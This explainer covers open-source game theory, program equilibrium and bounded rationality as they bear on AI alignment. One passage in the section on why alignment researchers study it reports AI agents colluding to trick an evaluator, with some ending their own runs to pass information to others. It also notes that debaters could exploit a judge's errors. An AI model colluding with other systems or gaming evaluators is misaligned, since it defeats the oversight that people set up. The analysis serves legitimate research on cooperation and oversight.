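# Bounded rationality and open-source game theory in AI alignment research

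## What changes when players can read each other's code

Open-source game theory studies how agents behave when they can read one another's source code before they act. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, has mostly dealt with players who cannot see each other's inner workings. The agents in open-source game theory are usually computer programs, although *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) extends the idea to a company that lets another company read its bylaws. Bounded rationality is decision-making by an agent with limited time, memory or reasoning power. It matters here because predicting what a program will do from its code takes computation, sometimes more than the agent can do.

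Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, trace the name to open-source software, whose code people can freely inspect and modify. Such software was the motivating example in the 2004 paper by Moshe Tennenholtz that introduced much of the framework. Economists who study open-source software ask why programmers and firms give code away and who pays for its upkeep, but in open-source game theory the code need not be public. The theory only assumes that the other player can read the code in time, and that the code they read is the code that actually runs.

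### The Prisoner's Dilemma

Researchers work out most of the theory on the Prisoner's Dilemma, a small game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) gives the usual history, in which Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation had two colleagues play a game of this form a hundred times in a row in early 1950. Albert Tucker added the story of the prisoners for an audience of psychologists. In it, a prosecutor offers each of two suspects, held in separate cells, freedom in return for a confession that convicts the other.

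With A's payoff first in each cell, the game looks like this:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| A defects | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

The numbers have a simple reading. Cooperating costs the cooperator 1 and hands the other player 3.

If B cooperates, A gets 2 for cooperating and 3 for defecting. If B defects, A gets −1 for cooperating and 0 for defecting. Defecting strictly dominates cooperating, meaning that it gives A a higher payoff whatever B does. A therefore does not need to guess what B will do. If B cooperates with probability p, A gets an average of 3p − 1 for cooperating and 3p for defecting, so defecting is better by 1 for every value of p.

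A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own. From mutual cooperation, either player can move from 2 to 3 by defecting. If only one player cooperates, that player can move from −1 to 0 by defecting. From mutual defection, a player who switches drops from 0 to −1, so neither switches. Mutual defection is therefore the only equilibrium, and it leaves each player with 0, although mutual cooperation would give each of them 2. Randomising does not add another equilibrium, since defecting is better by 1 against every p.

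None of this requires selfish players. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, describe two charitable funds with $10,000 each to give away. Both value work on global warming at 2 units per dollar, whoever pays for it. Each also values cleaning the streets of its own town at 3 units per dollar, and does not care about the other town. If both funds clean their streets, each gets 30,000 units of value. If both give to global warming, each gets 40,000. But if one cleans its streets while the other gives to global warming, the first gets 50,000 and the second gets 20,000. Each fund therefore does better by cleaning its streets whatever the other does, so both clean their streets.

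### Programs that take programs as input

A program's source code is the text of its instructions to a computer. Because it is text, another program can take it as input, much as a spell-checker takes a document. In a program game, each player submits a program, which reads the other programs' source code and then chooses that player's action.

The two simplest entrants, in a notation close to the Python that Critch and colleagues use, are these:

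```
def CooperateBot(opponent_source):
    return C

def DefectBot(opponent_source):
    return D
```

The first line of each program gives its name and a slot for the opponent's text, and the second gives the action. To play the match, the referee gives each program the other's two lines. Both programs ignore this input. CooperateBot returns C and DefectBot returns D, so the outcome is (C, D). The player who submitted CooperateBot gets a payoff of −1, and the player who submitted DefectBot gets 3.

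If these two were the only programs, the program game would be equivalent to the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, and submitting DefectBot would dominate. But a program's action can also depend on the text it receives. The calculation above held p fixed while A compared cooperating with defecting, but B's probability of cooperating can change with A's choice if B's program reads A's code. Suppose B's program cooperates with probability p when it reads a cooperating program and with probability q when it reads a defecting one. Submitting the cooperating program then gives A an expected payoff of 3p − 1, and submitting the defecting one gives 3q, so cooperating has the higher payoff whenever p exceeds q by more than 1/3. A would still prefer to defect against a cooperating B, but to defect A must submit a different program, and B's program may respond to that text by defecting too.

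Philosophers have explored a similar idea with people instead of programs. David Gauthier imagined transparent players, whose intentions are completely visible to others. One objection, raised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that a player might abandon a visible intention once there is something to gain by doing so. Programs do not have this problem in the same form, because the submitted code determines what happens and the player who submitted it cannot reconsider later.

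Conitzer and Oesterheld note that the people who submit the programs are themselves playing a game whose moves are programs, so the usual notion of Nash equilibrium applies. In the resulting program equilibrium, no player gains by submitting a different program. Critch and colleagues want the field to cover more than this. They think that even a single match between two fully specified programs can have an outcome that the designers would not foresee, and that it makes little sense to treat designers as being in equilibrium if they cannot tell what their own programs will do.

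### How this differs from playing again and again

Repetition is an older route to cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose the same two players play round after round forever, and a payoff one round later is worth a fraction γ of the same payoff now. Both follow grim trigger, which means they cooperate until somebody defects, then defect forever. A player who defects first gains 1 immediately (3 instead of 2) but loses 2 in every later round. The present value of that loss is 2γ/(1 − γ), which is at least as large as the gain when γ is at least 1/3. So sufficiently patient players can keep cooperating in equilibrium.

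That argument depends entirely on later rounds, and Conitzer and Oesterheld point out that some games, such as nuclear war, have none. In a program game, even if two strangers meet only once, a program can respond to its opponent's defection in the same round, because it has already read the opponent's code and doesn't need a record of past play. Repeated play and code reading can also be combined. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025), language models write programs that play ten rounds against each other, then write new ones after looking at the opponent's last program.

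### Why alignment researchers study it

Alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what the people responsible for them intend, is interested in program games because AI systems are software. People can copy them, so an agent may well meet a copy or near-copy of itself acting for somebody else. People can also inspect their code and observe their behavior in test environments. Nothing comparable is possible with human players. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) notes that *Nash equilibrium* and the other classical concepts come from a theory developed without mutual transparency in mind, and that they may be less relevant to AI agents whose code is open to other agents.

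These systems also increasingly interact with one another while acting for particular people. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner mention agents that manage a person's bank account or negotiate supply contracts. Such an agent has to protect the person it works for while still finding deals that benefit both sides. Training it to be nice to everyone is not enough, they argue, because a finance agent that gives away its owner's money without permission has failed its owner.

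A second reason is that aligning each system separately may not be enough. Conitzer and Oesterheld show this with a variant of the Traveler's Dilemma. Two AI agents provide a service together, each choosing a quality from 0 to 7 for its own part, and the service is only as good as the worse part. People care only about the quality of the service. The agents care about it too, but with one small flaw: whichever agent chooses the lower quality gets a bonus of 4, or each gets 2 if they tie. When both choose 7, each earns 9. An agent that drops to 6 earns 10. The other agent, still at 7, now earns only 6, and can get 9 by going down to 5. The agents have reason to keep undercutting each other until both choose 0, which is the only equilibrium and makes the service worthless. A longer quality scale can make the flaw arbitrarily small relative to the interest the agents share with people, but the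 equilibrium is still 0.

Not all cooperation among AI systems is welcome, however. Some safety methods have one system challenge or evaluate another, and these methods fail if the systems collude, meaning that they cooperate for their own benefit and defeat the purpose of the people who set up the interaction. Duclaux and colleagues cite reports on the OpenAI–Hugging Face incidents, in which AI agents worked together to trick the evaluator, and some ended their own runs to obtain information for others. They describe program games as one setting in which game theory can explain cooperation that looks irrational for the individual agent.

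Program games may not closely resemble the situation of present AI systems. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner contrast the code a language model writes with the model's weights, the learned numbers that produce its behaviour. They call the weights opaque, whereas people can inspect and test the code and sometimes formally verify it. Outsiders often lack access even to the weights, as in Duclaux and colleagues' example of a deployed model that others can query but whose internals they cannot inspect.

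### The regress, and three responses to it

In the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, A doesn't need to predict B, because defecting is better by 1 whatever B does. That changes when players can read each other's code. If A's program is to cooperate only with programs that cooperate back, it must work out what B's program does, which may in turn depend on what A's program does, and so on. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (2024) describes this as a familiar difficulty in game theory generally, since players who reason about each other may face an infinite recursion.

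With programs, the recursion can actually happen. Suppose each program begins by running the other. A's program starts B's program, which starts a new run of A's, which starts another run of B's, and so on. No run ever returns an action, and as Conitzer and Oesterheld observe, the two programs never halt.

Rules that depend on each other raise a second problem besides endless running. Suppose A's rule is to do the same as B, and B's rule is to do the opposite of A. No pair of actions fits both rules. If both players instead adopt the rule of doing the same as the other, two pairs fit, both cooperating and both defecting, and the rules don't determine which one occurs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry uses these cases to show how hard it is to specify which strategies are possible for transparent players. Some programs can still cooperate when each one's choice depends on the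 other's, because of a result in mathematical logic called Löb's theorem.

*Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) covers three ways for a program to deal with an opponent that is also reasoning about it. The program can try to prove what the opponent will do, using a formal system such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. It can simulate the opponent by running its code, with a small chance of acting immediately instead so that the chain of simulations ends. Or it can predict the opponent's action by assigning it something like a probability before any proof is available.

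Limits on computation matter for proof search, simulation and prediction, but for different reasons. A search through all possible proofs goes on forever when there is no proof to find. Capping the length of the proofs guarantees that the search ends, but the search will miss true statements whose proofs are too long. An agent that simulates its opponent has to run the opponent's program, and if the opponent is simulating too, each layer of simulation adds more computation. Prediction is useful mainly because computation is limited, since an agent that could finish every calculation would seldom need a probability for what a given program returns.

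An agent that has thought for a while without reaching a conclusion still takes an action, even if that action is only further delay. Critch and colleagues regard this as a key feature of bounded rationality. In a program game, the opponent can read this fallback action in the source code, so it becomes part of the strategy. According to *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (2023), work on program equilibrium assumes that access to the other player's code is free, with one exception that discounts payoffs for the time a program takes. John Nash had raised the problem of limited reasoning much earlier, in his comments on a draft of Flood's report on the 1950 experiment. He did not expect the players to reach the equilibrium of a hundred-move game, because he thought people cannot reason backwards through that many moves.

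## Bounded rationality and the strategic effect of limited computation

Nash's doubt about the hundred-move game experiment also applies to much of economics. Economists commonly assumed that a decision-maker knows the options, ranks the outcomes consistently, and can calculate which option is best. Herbert Simon's *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) proposed replacing this "global rationality" with behaviour that fits the information and computing capacity people actually have. Simon treated limited computing capacity as an ordinary constraint, like an animal's top speed. The phrase "bounded rationality" came two years later.

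One of Simon's examples is a person selling a house. Offers arrive one at a time, and the seller has to accept or refuse each before seeing the next. The seller decides that $15,000 is acceptable and takes the first offer that reaches it. A later buyer might have paid $25,000, but the seller did not have to list every possible buyer and estimate what each would pay. Simon thought that chess players similarly look for a move that seems to lead to a clearly won position, then check only the replies that could spoil it. He tried this method on two middle-game positions, where eight moves by each side allow about 10^24 legal continuations, and needed to examine fewer than 100.

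People now use "bounded rationality" for at least three different things. The first is satisficing, which is what the house seller does by stopping at the first offer that is good enough. The second is systematic error, a predictable mistake such as letting the first offer distort one's judgement of all the later ones, which a seller could make even with plenty of time. *(Ir)rationality in AI* (Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi, 2023) credits Richard Thaler, building on the work of Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, with bringing such findings from psychology into economics. The third is bounded optimality, which means making the best possible use of limited resources. The seller would achieve it by handling offers with the best rule the seller has the time and ability to apply.

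It can be hard to tell from behaviour alone which of these is going on. Psychologists have found that people give too much weight to early evidence and sometimes ignore later evidence. *Algorithmic Rationality* (Halpern and Pass, 2014) describes an agent that must guess a hidden bit from a series of unreliable signals and loses a little utility for each one it reads. After a certain number of signals, the agent's estimate is good enough that reading another would lower its expected utility, so it ignores the rest. Someone who didn't know that reading signals reduces the agent's utility would probably call this a bias.

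### The best program for a given machine

Russell and Subramanian defined bounded optimality precisely in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995). They were unhappy with a standard used in much of AI research, which counts a program as rational if it eventually returns the choice that would have been right when it started computing. A chess program could meet this standard while taking 10^50 times too long to choose its move, and it would lose on time under tournament rules.

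Their alternative is to look for the best program instead of the best action. Let M be a machine, L the set of programs that M can run, and E the environments the agent may face. Write V(l, M, E) for the average value of what happens when program l runs on M in those environments. The agent is bounded-optimal if its program is

l* = argmax V(l, M, E), taken over all l in L.

Such a program always exists, because M can run only finitely many programs. It may play some bad moves, but no other program that M can run does better on average.

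An example from their paper shows how the best decision rule depends on the environment. An agent can choose among three rules, which take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and produce decisions worth 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. If the deadline is fixed at 8 seconds, the agent should run the 7-second rule, and if it is fixed at 6, the 5-second rule. Suppose instead that the deadline is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 10 seconds, and that a late decision is worth nothing. The 7-second rule finishes in time with probability 0.3, so its average value is 0.21. The 5-second rule finishes in time with probability 0.5, so its average value is 0.25, which makes it the better choice even though its decisions are worse. A mail-sorting machine faces this kind of problem because it must send each letter to a bin before the next one arrives at an unpredictable time.

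Extra computing capacity cannot hurt a single agent in a fixed environment, because a larger machine that can run every program the smaller one could, just as fast, has a best program at least as good. This no longer holds when the environment contains another player who responds to what the agent is able to do.

### Counting to a hundred

Suppose two players play the Prisoner's Dilemma exactly 100 times, and both know this. In round 100 there are no later rounds to affect, so both defect. Since nothing in round 99 can change that, both defect in round 99 too, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round. In every Nash equilibrium the players defect throughout and each earns 0, but in experiments people often cooperate.

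In the mid-1980s, Abraham Neyman and Ariel Rubinstein each studied repeated games in which players must act through finite automata, one of the simplest models of a computer. A finite automaton has a fixed number of internal states, which measures its size. Each state specifies an action, and a rule determines the next state from the current one and the other player's last move. An automaton responds to the other player's moves but cannot read the other player's code, so this is an ordinary repeated game, not a program game. Each player still chooses a program in advance, as in bounded optimality.

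Grim trigger, which can sustain cooperation when play goes on forever, needs two states:

| State | Action | Next state if the other cooperates | Next state if the other defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (start) | Cooperate | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | Defect | 2 | 2 |

If both players use it, they cooperate for all 100 rounds and earn 200 each. A player who instead first defects in round t earns 2 in each of the t − 1 earlier rounds, 3 in round t, and at most 0 afterwards, for a total of at most 2t + 1.

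| First defection against grim trigger | Highest total payoff | States needed |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 200 | 1 |
| Round 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Round 50 | 101 | 50 |
| Round 99 | 199 | 99 |
| Round 100 | 201 | 100 |

An automaton can gain only by defecting in the last round, which takes 100 states. Until it defects, its input is the same every round, because the other player always cooperates. Only its state can therefore distinguish round 100 from round 57. If it has fewer than 100 states, it must return to an earlier state by round 100, and from then on it repeats the same cycle. So it either defects by round 99, earning at most 199, or never defects. If neither player can have more than 99 states, neither can improve on 200, and cooperation throughout is an equilibrium.

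This works only if the players know the cap, since a player with a secret hundredth state could collect 201. Mutual defection is also still an equilibrium, because if one player always defects, the other can do no better than defect as well. The cap adds an equilibrium worth 200 to each player, which two players with unlimited machines cannot have.

### How large the machines can be

Neyman's theorem, announced in *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1985), also allows automata with many more states than the game has rounds. For any whole number k, if the number of rounds T is large enough and each player's automaton has between T^(1/k) and T^k states, there is an equilibrium in which the average payoff per round is within 1/k of the payoff from mutual cooperation. With k = 10, each player averages at least 1.9 per round, compared with 2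 for mutual cooperation, even if the automata have as many as T^10 states.

This is surprising, because such machines could easily count to T. According to Halpern and Pass, the equilibria work by giving the automata another use for their states. The players choose random moves for a short stretch, and the strategies force them to remember those moves, which takes many states. The equilibrium strategies are mixed, meaning that each player chooses an automaton at random.

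Neyman's later survey, *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata*, gives a more general version for two-player games, in which only the smaller machine needs a limit. Its number of states must grow with the number of rounds, but more slowly than exponentially. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the equilibrium payoffs of long games then come close to every possible pair of average payoffs in which neither player gets less than 0. So the limits allow cooperation but don't guarantee it, since mutual defection and many lopsided arrangements are also equilibria.

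If both machines are exponentially large, the effect disappears, and the equilibrium payoffs are those of the unrestricted game. In the 100-round game, an automaton with 2^100 − 1 states, about 10^30, can use a separate state for each possible history of the other player's moves, so it can carry out any strategy. Neyman's results concern what happens as games get longer, and they do not give the exact size at which cooperation becomes impossible in a 100-round game.

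Russell and Subramanian regard Neyman's theorem as essentially a result about bounded optimality, with memory limited instead of speed. Later work on open-source game theory limits other things, such as the length of the proofs a program can search.

### When every state has a price

Neyman limited the number of states each player's machine could have. Rubinstein (1986), in *Finite Automata Play the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, set no limit, but his players prefer the machine with fewer states when two machines earn the same average payoff. His game has no last round. He required each player's machine to be optimal at every stage of the game, and under this condition cooperation cannot be the outcome.

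Grim trigger shows how a preference for small machines can undermine cooperation. When both players use it, neither machine ever enters its punishing state, so a player can delete that state without changing its average payoff. But the smaller machine always cooperates, so the other player can defect against it forever. Rubinstein and Abreu (1988), in *The Structure of Nash Equilibrium in Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, studied the ordinary Nash equilibria of such games and found that penalizing extra states rules out some payoffs that would otherwise be possible. This result depends on the details of the model. Hernández and Solan (2014), in *Bounded Computational Capacity Equilibrium*, recover the full range of payoffs when memory use is penalized and players can choose their automata at random.

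Halpern and Pass generalise the idea that computation lowers a player's utility. Each player chooses a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a general-purpose computer. A complexity function assigns a number to each machine together with its input. The number can stand for running time, memory, program length or some mixture, and a player's utility depends on everyone's actions and on these numbers. Because the number depends on the input, the same machine can have a low number on easy cases and a high one on hard cases.

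They begin with a one-player game. The player sees a large odd number and can either say whether it is prime or decline to answer. A correct answer pays $2, a wrong one costs $1,000, and declining pays $1. If computation is free, the player should always work out the answer, however long the number. If computation has a cost, the player should decline beyond some length, because working out the answer gains at most $1 over declining.

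In games with several players, computation costs can remove equilibria altogether. Without them, rock-paper-scissors has one equilibrium, in which both players choose each move with probability 1/3. Halpern and Pass deduct 1 from a player's payoff for using a machine that always makes the same move and 2 for using one that randomises. A player who randomises could then do better by switching to a fixed move, because some fixed move does at least as well against the opponent's strategy and its deduction is smaller by 1. Neither player would therefore randomise in equilibrium. But if both make fixed moves, at least one of them could do better by switching to the move that beats the other's, so the game has no equilibrium. *Sequential Equilibrium in Computational Games* (2014) restates the corresponding positive result, that an equilibrium must exist if randomising costs nothing and the probabilities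 in the game are computable.

A penalty for using memory can also restore cooperation in a game with a known last round. Halpern and Pass consider tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's previous move. They assume that each player receives that move as an input, so copying it needs no memory, but keeping track of the round number does. Without the penalty, the best reply to tit for tat is to play the same way until the last round and then defect, which gains 2 in the payoffs they use. If each round of delay multiplies a payoff's value by δ, this gain is worth 2δ^N in a game of N rounds. When δ is above 1/2, N is more than 2, and the penalty is at least 2δ^N, it is an equilibrium for both players to use tit for tat. With δ = 0.9, the required penalty is about 0.7 in a game of 10 rounds, but only about 0.00005 in a game of 100.

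The burden of computation undermines cooperation in Rubinstein's model but supports it in the tit-for-tat example, because it falls on different abilities. In Rubinstein's model, the ability to punish takes up a state, and players would rather do without a punishment they never use. In the tit-for-tat example, punishing adds no burden, but counting the rounds in order to defect in the last one does. Halpern and Pass suggest testing their explanation by showing people a counter of the rounds remaining. If people then cooperated less, that would suggest that keeping count had been a burden.

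Halpern and Pass acknowledge that their framework can make almost any strategy an equilibrium if switching away from it is assigned a high enough cost, so a cost assumption needs independent support. They also assume that players know the cost of every machine and can find the best one without any computational cost. A player who had trouble calculating would have trouble with that too. Work on logical induction and bounded inductive rationality deals with agents that are uncertain about the results of unfinished calculations.

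### Limits as weaknesses

Limits on computation sometimes help players cooperate, but they also cause mistakes and leave players open to exploitation by anyone with more capacity. In the 100-round game, an automaton capped at one state can only cooperate every time or defect every time. It cannot retaliate, so defecting every time is again the better choice whatever the other player does. Caps from 2 to 99 states help because they allow retaliation but prevent an automaton from counting the rounds accurately. There is no general reason to expect a limit to fall in that range.

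Unequal limits let the stronger player take advantage of the weaker one. Suppose one player can have at most 98 states and the other has no cap. The capped player uses grim trigger, and the other cooperates until round 100 and then defects. The capped player ends with 197 and the other with 201. The capped player would like to defect earlier, but the latest it can do so is round 98, which also earns 197. These strategies form an equilibrium, and the capped player still does far better than the 0 it would get if both players defected in every round.

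In games of pure conflict, an outmatched player loses much more. In matching pennies, each player picks heads or tails, and one player wins 1 from the other if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. When equally matched players play well, each averages 0. Neyman's survey includes a proof that a player whose automaton is exponentially larger than the opponent's can win nearly every round in the long run. The larger automaton tests possible patterns in the smaller one's play until one fits, then exploits that pattern from then on. Elchanan Ben-Porath had earlier proved that if the larger automaton's size grows more slowly than exponentially in the smaller one's, its advantage shrinks to zero as both grow.

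The cooperative equilibria may also be fragile. *Time and the Prisoner's Dilemma* objects that cooperation among automata usually depends on "exhausting" the machine with a pattern complicated enough to use all its capacity, and that any noise makes such a pattern collapse. This is a fair criticism of the equilibria behind Neyman's theorem. Grim trigger uses only two states and doesn't depend on exhaustion, but it is also fragile under noise because one accidental defection ends cooperation permanently.

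Simulations in which successful strategies spread have mixed results. Nachbar's *Evolution in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma* found that other strategies eventually exploit cooperation and drive it out, although partial cooperation can last a long time first. In *Finite automata play repeated prisoners dilemma with information*, a population of automata that starts out mostly hostile evolves towards cooperation. This cooperation breaks down when larger machines are penalized, much as in Rubinstein's model, but survives a penalty for switching states often. The objection therefore seems right about limits in general. The limits that help cooperation are those that make cheating harder than punishing, and whether a real agent has such a limit depends on the agent.

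### What the Alignment Project asks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, includes bounded rationality in the research agenda of its Alignment Project. AISI's *Economic Theory and Game Theory* starts from the problem of predicting how powerful AI systems will behave. Researchers can currently extrapolate from weaker systems, calculate what agents with unlimited computation would do in equilibrium, or calculate the best strategies for agents with limited computation. AISI asks whether behavioural economics or another field offers an approach that predicts meaningfully different behaviour, because a safety method designed for one kind of agent may not work on another.

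AISI's more specific questions are about supervising systems more capable than their supervisors. One concerns debate, a proposed method in which AI systems argue against each other before a less capable judge. Existing analyses mostly describe the participants' limits using complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory needed to solve them. AISI asks whether the debate game would have different equilibria under other descriptions of bounded rationality. For instance, a debater could learn to exploit a judge's systematic errors, which would be missed by an analysis that assumes the best play available within a computing budget.

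AISI also asks what "more capable" should mean when people use a series of AI models to supervise ever stronger ones, and whether some definitions would make the plan harder or impossible. The definition matters a great deal in matching pennies between large automata, where a machine with the square of its opponent's number of states gains almost nothing in the long run, but an exponentially larger one wins nearly every round. These results concern a simple game between simple machines, and nobody has shown that supervision has a similar threshold. AISI suggests studying cases where both sides have limits but the supervisor's are much tighter, and points to existing work on proof systems in which the party supplying a proof has more computing power than the party checking it.

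## Program equilibrium and its folk theorem

The automata in the 100-round game can sustain cooperation only if their size is limited, but programs that read each other's code can sustain it in a single round with no limit on computing power. We need a formal definition of the game to say which outcomes these programs can sustain.

### The definition

Take any ordinary game, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, and call it the base game. In the program game, player 1 chooses a program p₁ from a set P₁, and player 2 chooses p₂ from a set P₂. Each program then runs with the other's text as its input. If p₁(p₂) is the action that p₁ returns when it reads p₂, the outcome is

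(p₁(p₂), p₂(p₁)).

Player 1's payoff, U₁(p₁, p₂), is what the base game pays player 1 for this pair of actions, or the average payoff if the programs randomise. The two programs form a program equilibrium if

U₁(p₁, p₂) ≥ U₁(q, p₂) for every program q in P₁,

and the matching condition holds for player 2. This is the usual condition for a Nash equilibrium, with programs in place of actions. But replacing p₁ with q can also change player 2's action, from p₂(p₁) to p₂(q).

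*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) restricted the sets P₁ and P₂, because a program that runs forever returns no action. Tennenholtz defined a small language with conditions, comparisons and instructions to act, but no loops, so every program halts. A player who submits a faulty program gets a lower payoff than any in the base game, and everyone else gets a higher one, so nobody has a reason to submit one. Programs in this language can compare each other's texts but cannot run them.

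### Where the idea came from

Tennenholtz started from John von Neumann's 1945 report on the design of an early computer, which explained that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that programs can read. Other researchers had already applied this idea to games. Oesterheld told Daniel Filan in episode 49 of the AXRP podcast that somebody first proposed the setting around 1984 and that others reinvented it about three times. The early work all led to the same program, now usually called CliqueBot, which cooperates if its opponent's text is identical to its own and otherwise defects.

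Preston McAfee's 1984 version dealt with how a program can refer to its own text. A program cannot contain its whole text in quotation marks, because the quotation would have to be as long as the program around it. McAfee solved this with quining, in which the program stores a template of itself with one gap, and an instruction to fill the gap with a quoted copy of the template. Following the instruction produces the program's complete text, which it can then compare with the opponent's.

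J. V. Howard published the idea in 1988, with the program written in both English and a programming language. *Program equilibrium* (van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge, 2013) credits him with introducing the concept, although McAfee's report came out in 1984. In 1998, Ariel Rubinstein treated the setting as a game between Turing machines and gave an early version of the folk theorem, which extends the idea beyond the Prisoner's Dilemma. Tennenholtz added the name, the formal language and a theorem for any number of players.

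### CliqueBot

In the notation used earlier, with `CliqueBot.source` standing for the program's own text, CliqueBot is

```
def CliqueBot(opponent_source):
    if opponent_source == CliqueBot.source:
        return C
    else:
        return D
```

With A's payoff first, its matches against the two simplest programs and against itself turn out as follows:

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | CliqueBot |
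|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 2, 2 | −1, 3 | −1, 3 |
| DefectBot | 3, −1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| CliqueBot | 3, −1 | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

If both players submit CliqueBot, the texts match and each player gets 2. If A switches to any other program the language allows, B's CliqueBot reads a text that differs from its own and defects. A then gets 0 if its new program defects and −1 if it cooperates. Both are less than 2, so A has no reason to switch, and the same is true of B. Two CliqueBots are therefore in equilibrium.

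Now suppose B adds a comment to the code, a note for human readers that the computer ignores. Each program cooperates only with an exact copy of itself, so both defect, and each player gets 0 instead of 2. Oesterheld pointed out to Filan that adding a space or rewording the rule as "if the programs are different, defect, else cooperate" has the same effect.

A program that behaves exactly like CliqueBot can still do badly against it. Nakayama, in *Mutual Cooperation and Unilateral Altruism in a One-Shot Prisoner’s Dilemma*, proves that such programs exist. One example is a program that stores CliqueBot's text and cooperates only with opponents whose text matches that text. It returns the same action as CliqueBot against every possible opponent. But its own text is different, so when the two meet, it cooperates and gets −1, while CliqueBot defects and gets 3.

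Howard had already noticed that his program could not cooperate with a differently written program that behaved identically. Nakayama addresses this by having programs cooperate with a whole family of programs, such as all those made by adding useless instructions to a common ancestor. An algorithm can check whether a program belongs to such a family, so adding useless instructions need not prevent cooperation. But the family cannot include every program that behaves the same way, because Rice's theorem implies that no algorithm can check this for arbitrary programs. Programs from unrelated families still defect against each other.

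The players could instead agree on a text beforehand. Oesterheld thinks this may work in some cases, but he expects it to be very difficult when people write their programs independently, at different times, and for more complicated tasks than a single Prisoner's Dilemma. Much of the later research therefore looks for programs that respond to what the opponent does. FairBot searches for a proof that its opponent will cooperate, and other programs simulate the opponent. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* calls Tennenholtz's equilibria "very brittle". But the definition of program equilibrium does not distinguish brittle equilibria from robust ones, and two CliqueBots satisfy it as fully as two FairBots. According to Oesterheld, researchers mostly rely on an intuitive idea of robustness and have not turned it into a formal solution concept.

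### Tennenholtz's folk theorem

CliqueBot is a special case of a much more general construction. The general result needs the idea of a minimax value, which is the lowest average payoff that the other players can force on someone who responds as well as possible to their strategies. For player 1 in a two-player game,

v₁ = min over σ₂ of max over s₁ of u₁(s₁, σ₂),

where s₁ is an action of player 1, σ₂ is a possibly random strategy of player 2, and u₁ is player 1's average payoff in the base game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma each player's minimax value is 0, since the harshest thing B can do is defect, and A can then get 0 by defecting too.

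According to Tennenholtz's theorem, a set of payoffs with one payoff for each player arises in some program equilibrium if and only if it is feasible and individually rational. Payoffs are feasible if the players can produce them on average by each choosing an action or randomising independently among actions. They are individually rational if each player gets at least their minimax value.

In the equilibrium, all players submit the same program. Its text lists each player's agreed strategy and, for each player, the strategies the others should use to hold that player to the minimax value. When the program runs, it compares its text with the other programs' texts. If they all match, it plays its own player's agreed strategy. If one differs, it plays the strategy listed for punishing the player who submitted it.

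No player gains by submitting a different program, because a player who does so gets at most the minimax value, and the agreement already gives at least that much. Conversely, a player in a two-player game can always submit a program that ignores the opponent's text and plays a strategy guaranteeing the minimax value on average, so no equilibrium can give that player less.

The theorem covers a very wide range of agreements. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, if A cooperates with probability p and B with probability q, A averages 3q − p and B averages 3p − q. All of the following are equilibria if both players submit the corresponding program:

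| Agreement | A cooperates with probability | B cooperates with probability | A's average | B's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full cooperation | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Lopsided | 0.4 | 1 | 2.6 | 0.2 |
| Wasteful | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Mutual defection | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

B might resent the lopsided agreement, but a different program would bring B at most 0.

### A lottery that neither player controls

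In some games, players who randomise separately cannot reach the best outcomes. Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010), in *A commitment folk theorem*, give an example in which two players each choose whether to fight or relinquish:

| | B fights | B relinquishes |
|---|---|---|
| A fights | 2, 2 | 10, 0 |
| A relinquishes | 0, 10 | 0, 0 |

If a fair coin decided which player relinquishes, each would average 5. Programs that randomise independently cannot coordinate this way, because sometimes both will fight and sometimes both will relinquish. The highest equal average they can achieve is 3⅛, when each fights with probability 5/8.

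Kalai and colleagues write about "commitment devices" instead of programs. A device can be a contract, a newspaper advertisement or a lawyer. In one of their examples, each party to a divorce can hire a tough lawyer, who is always aggressive, or a flexible one, who cooperates only with another flexible lawyer. The lawyers know each other's types, so hiring the flexible one works much like submitting CliqueBot. A device responds to the other player's device, not to the resulting action, which avoids contradictory commitments. For example, if two shops both advertised a price of $500 and promised to undercut any competitor's price by $50, no pair of prices would keep both promises.

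For the general result, each player submits a description of a lottery over outcomes, a number between 0 and 1, and a fallback action. If the two descriptions are the same, the devices add the numbers and use the part after the decimal point to pick the outcome. In the fighting game, the players might agree that B relinquishes if the result is below 0.5 and that A relinquishes otherwise. If A submits 0.7 and B submits 0.6, the sum is 1.3 and the result is 0.3, so B relinquishes. A cannot bias the result, because if B picks a number uniformly at random, the result is uniformly random whatever A picks. If the descriptions differ, each device plays its fallback action, which its owner drew in advance from the strategy that punishes the other player.

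With these devices, two players can reach in equilibrium the expected payoffs of any lottery over outcomes that gives each player at least their minimax value. A single set of devices is enough for all these equilibria. This set must be infinite in most games, but for any given whole number n, a finite set is enough for lotteries whose probabilities are multiples of 1/n.

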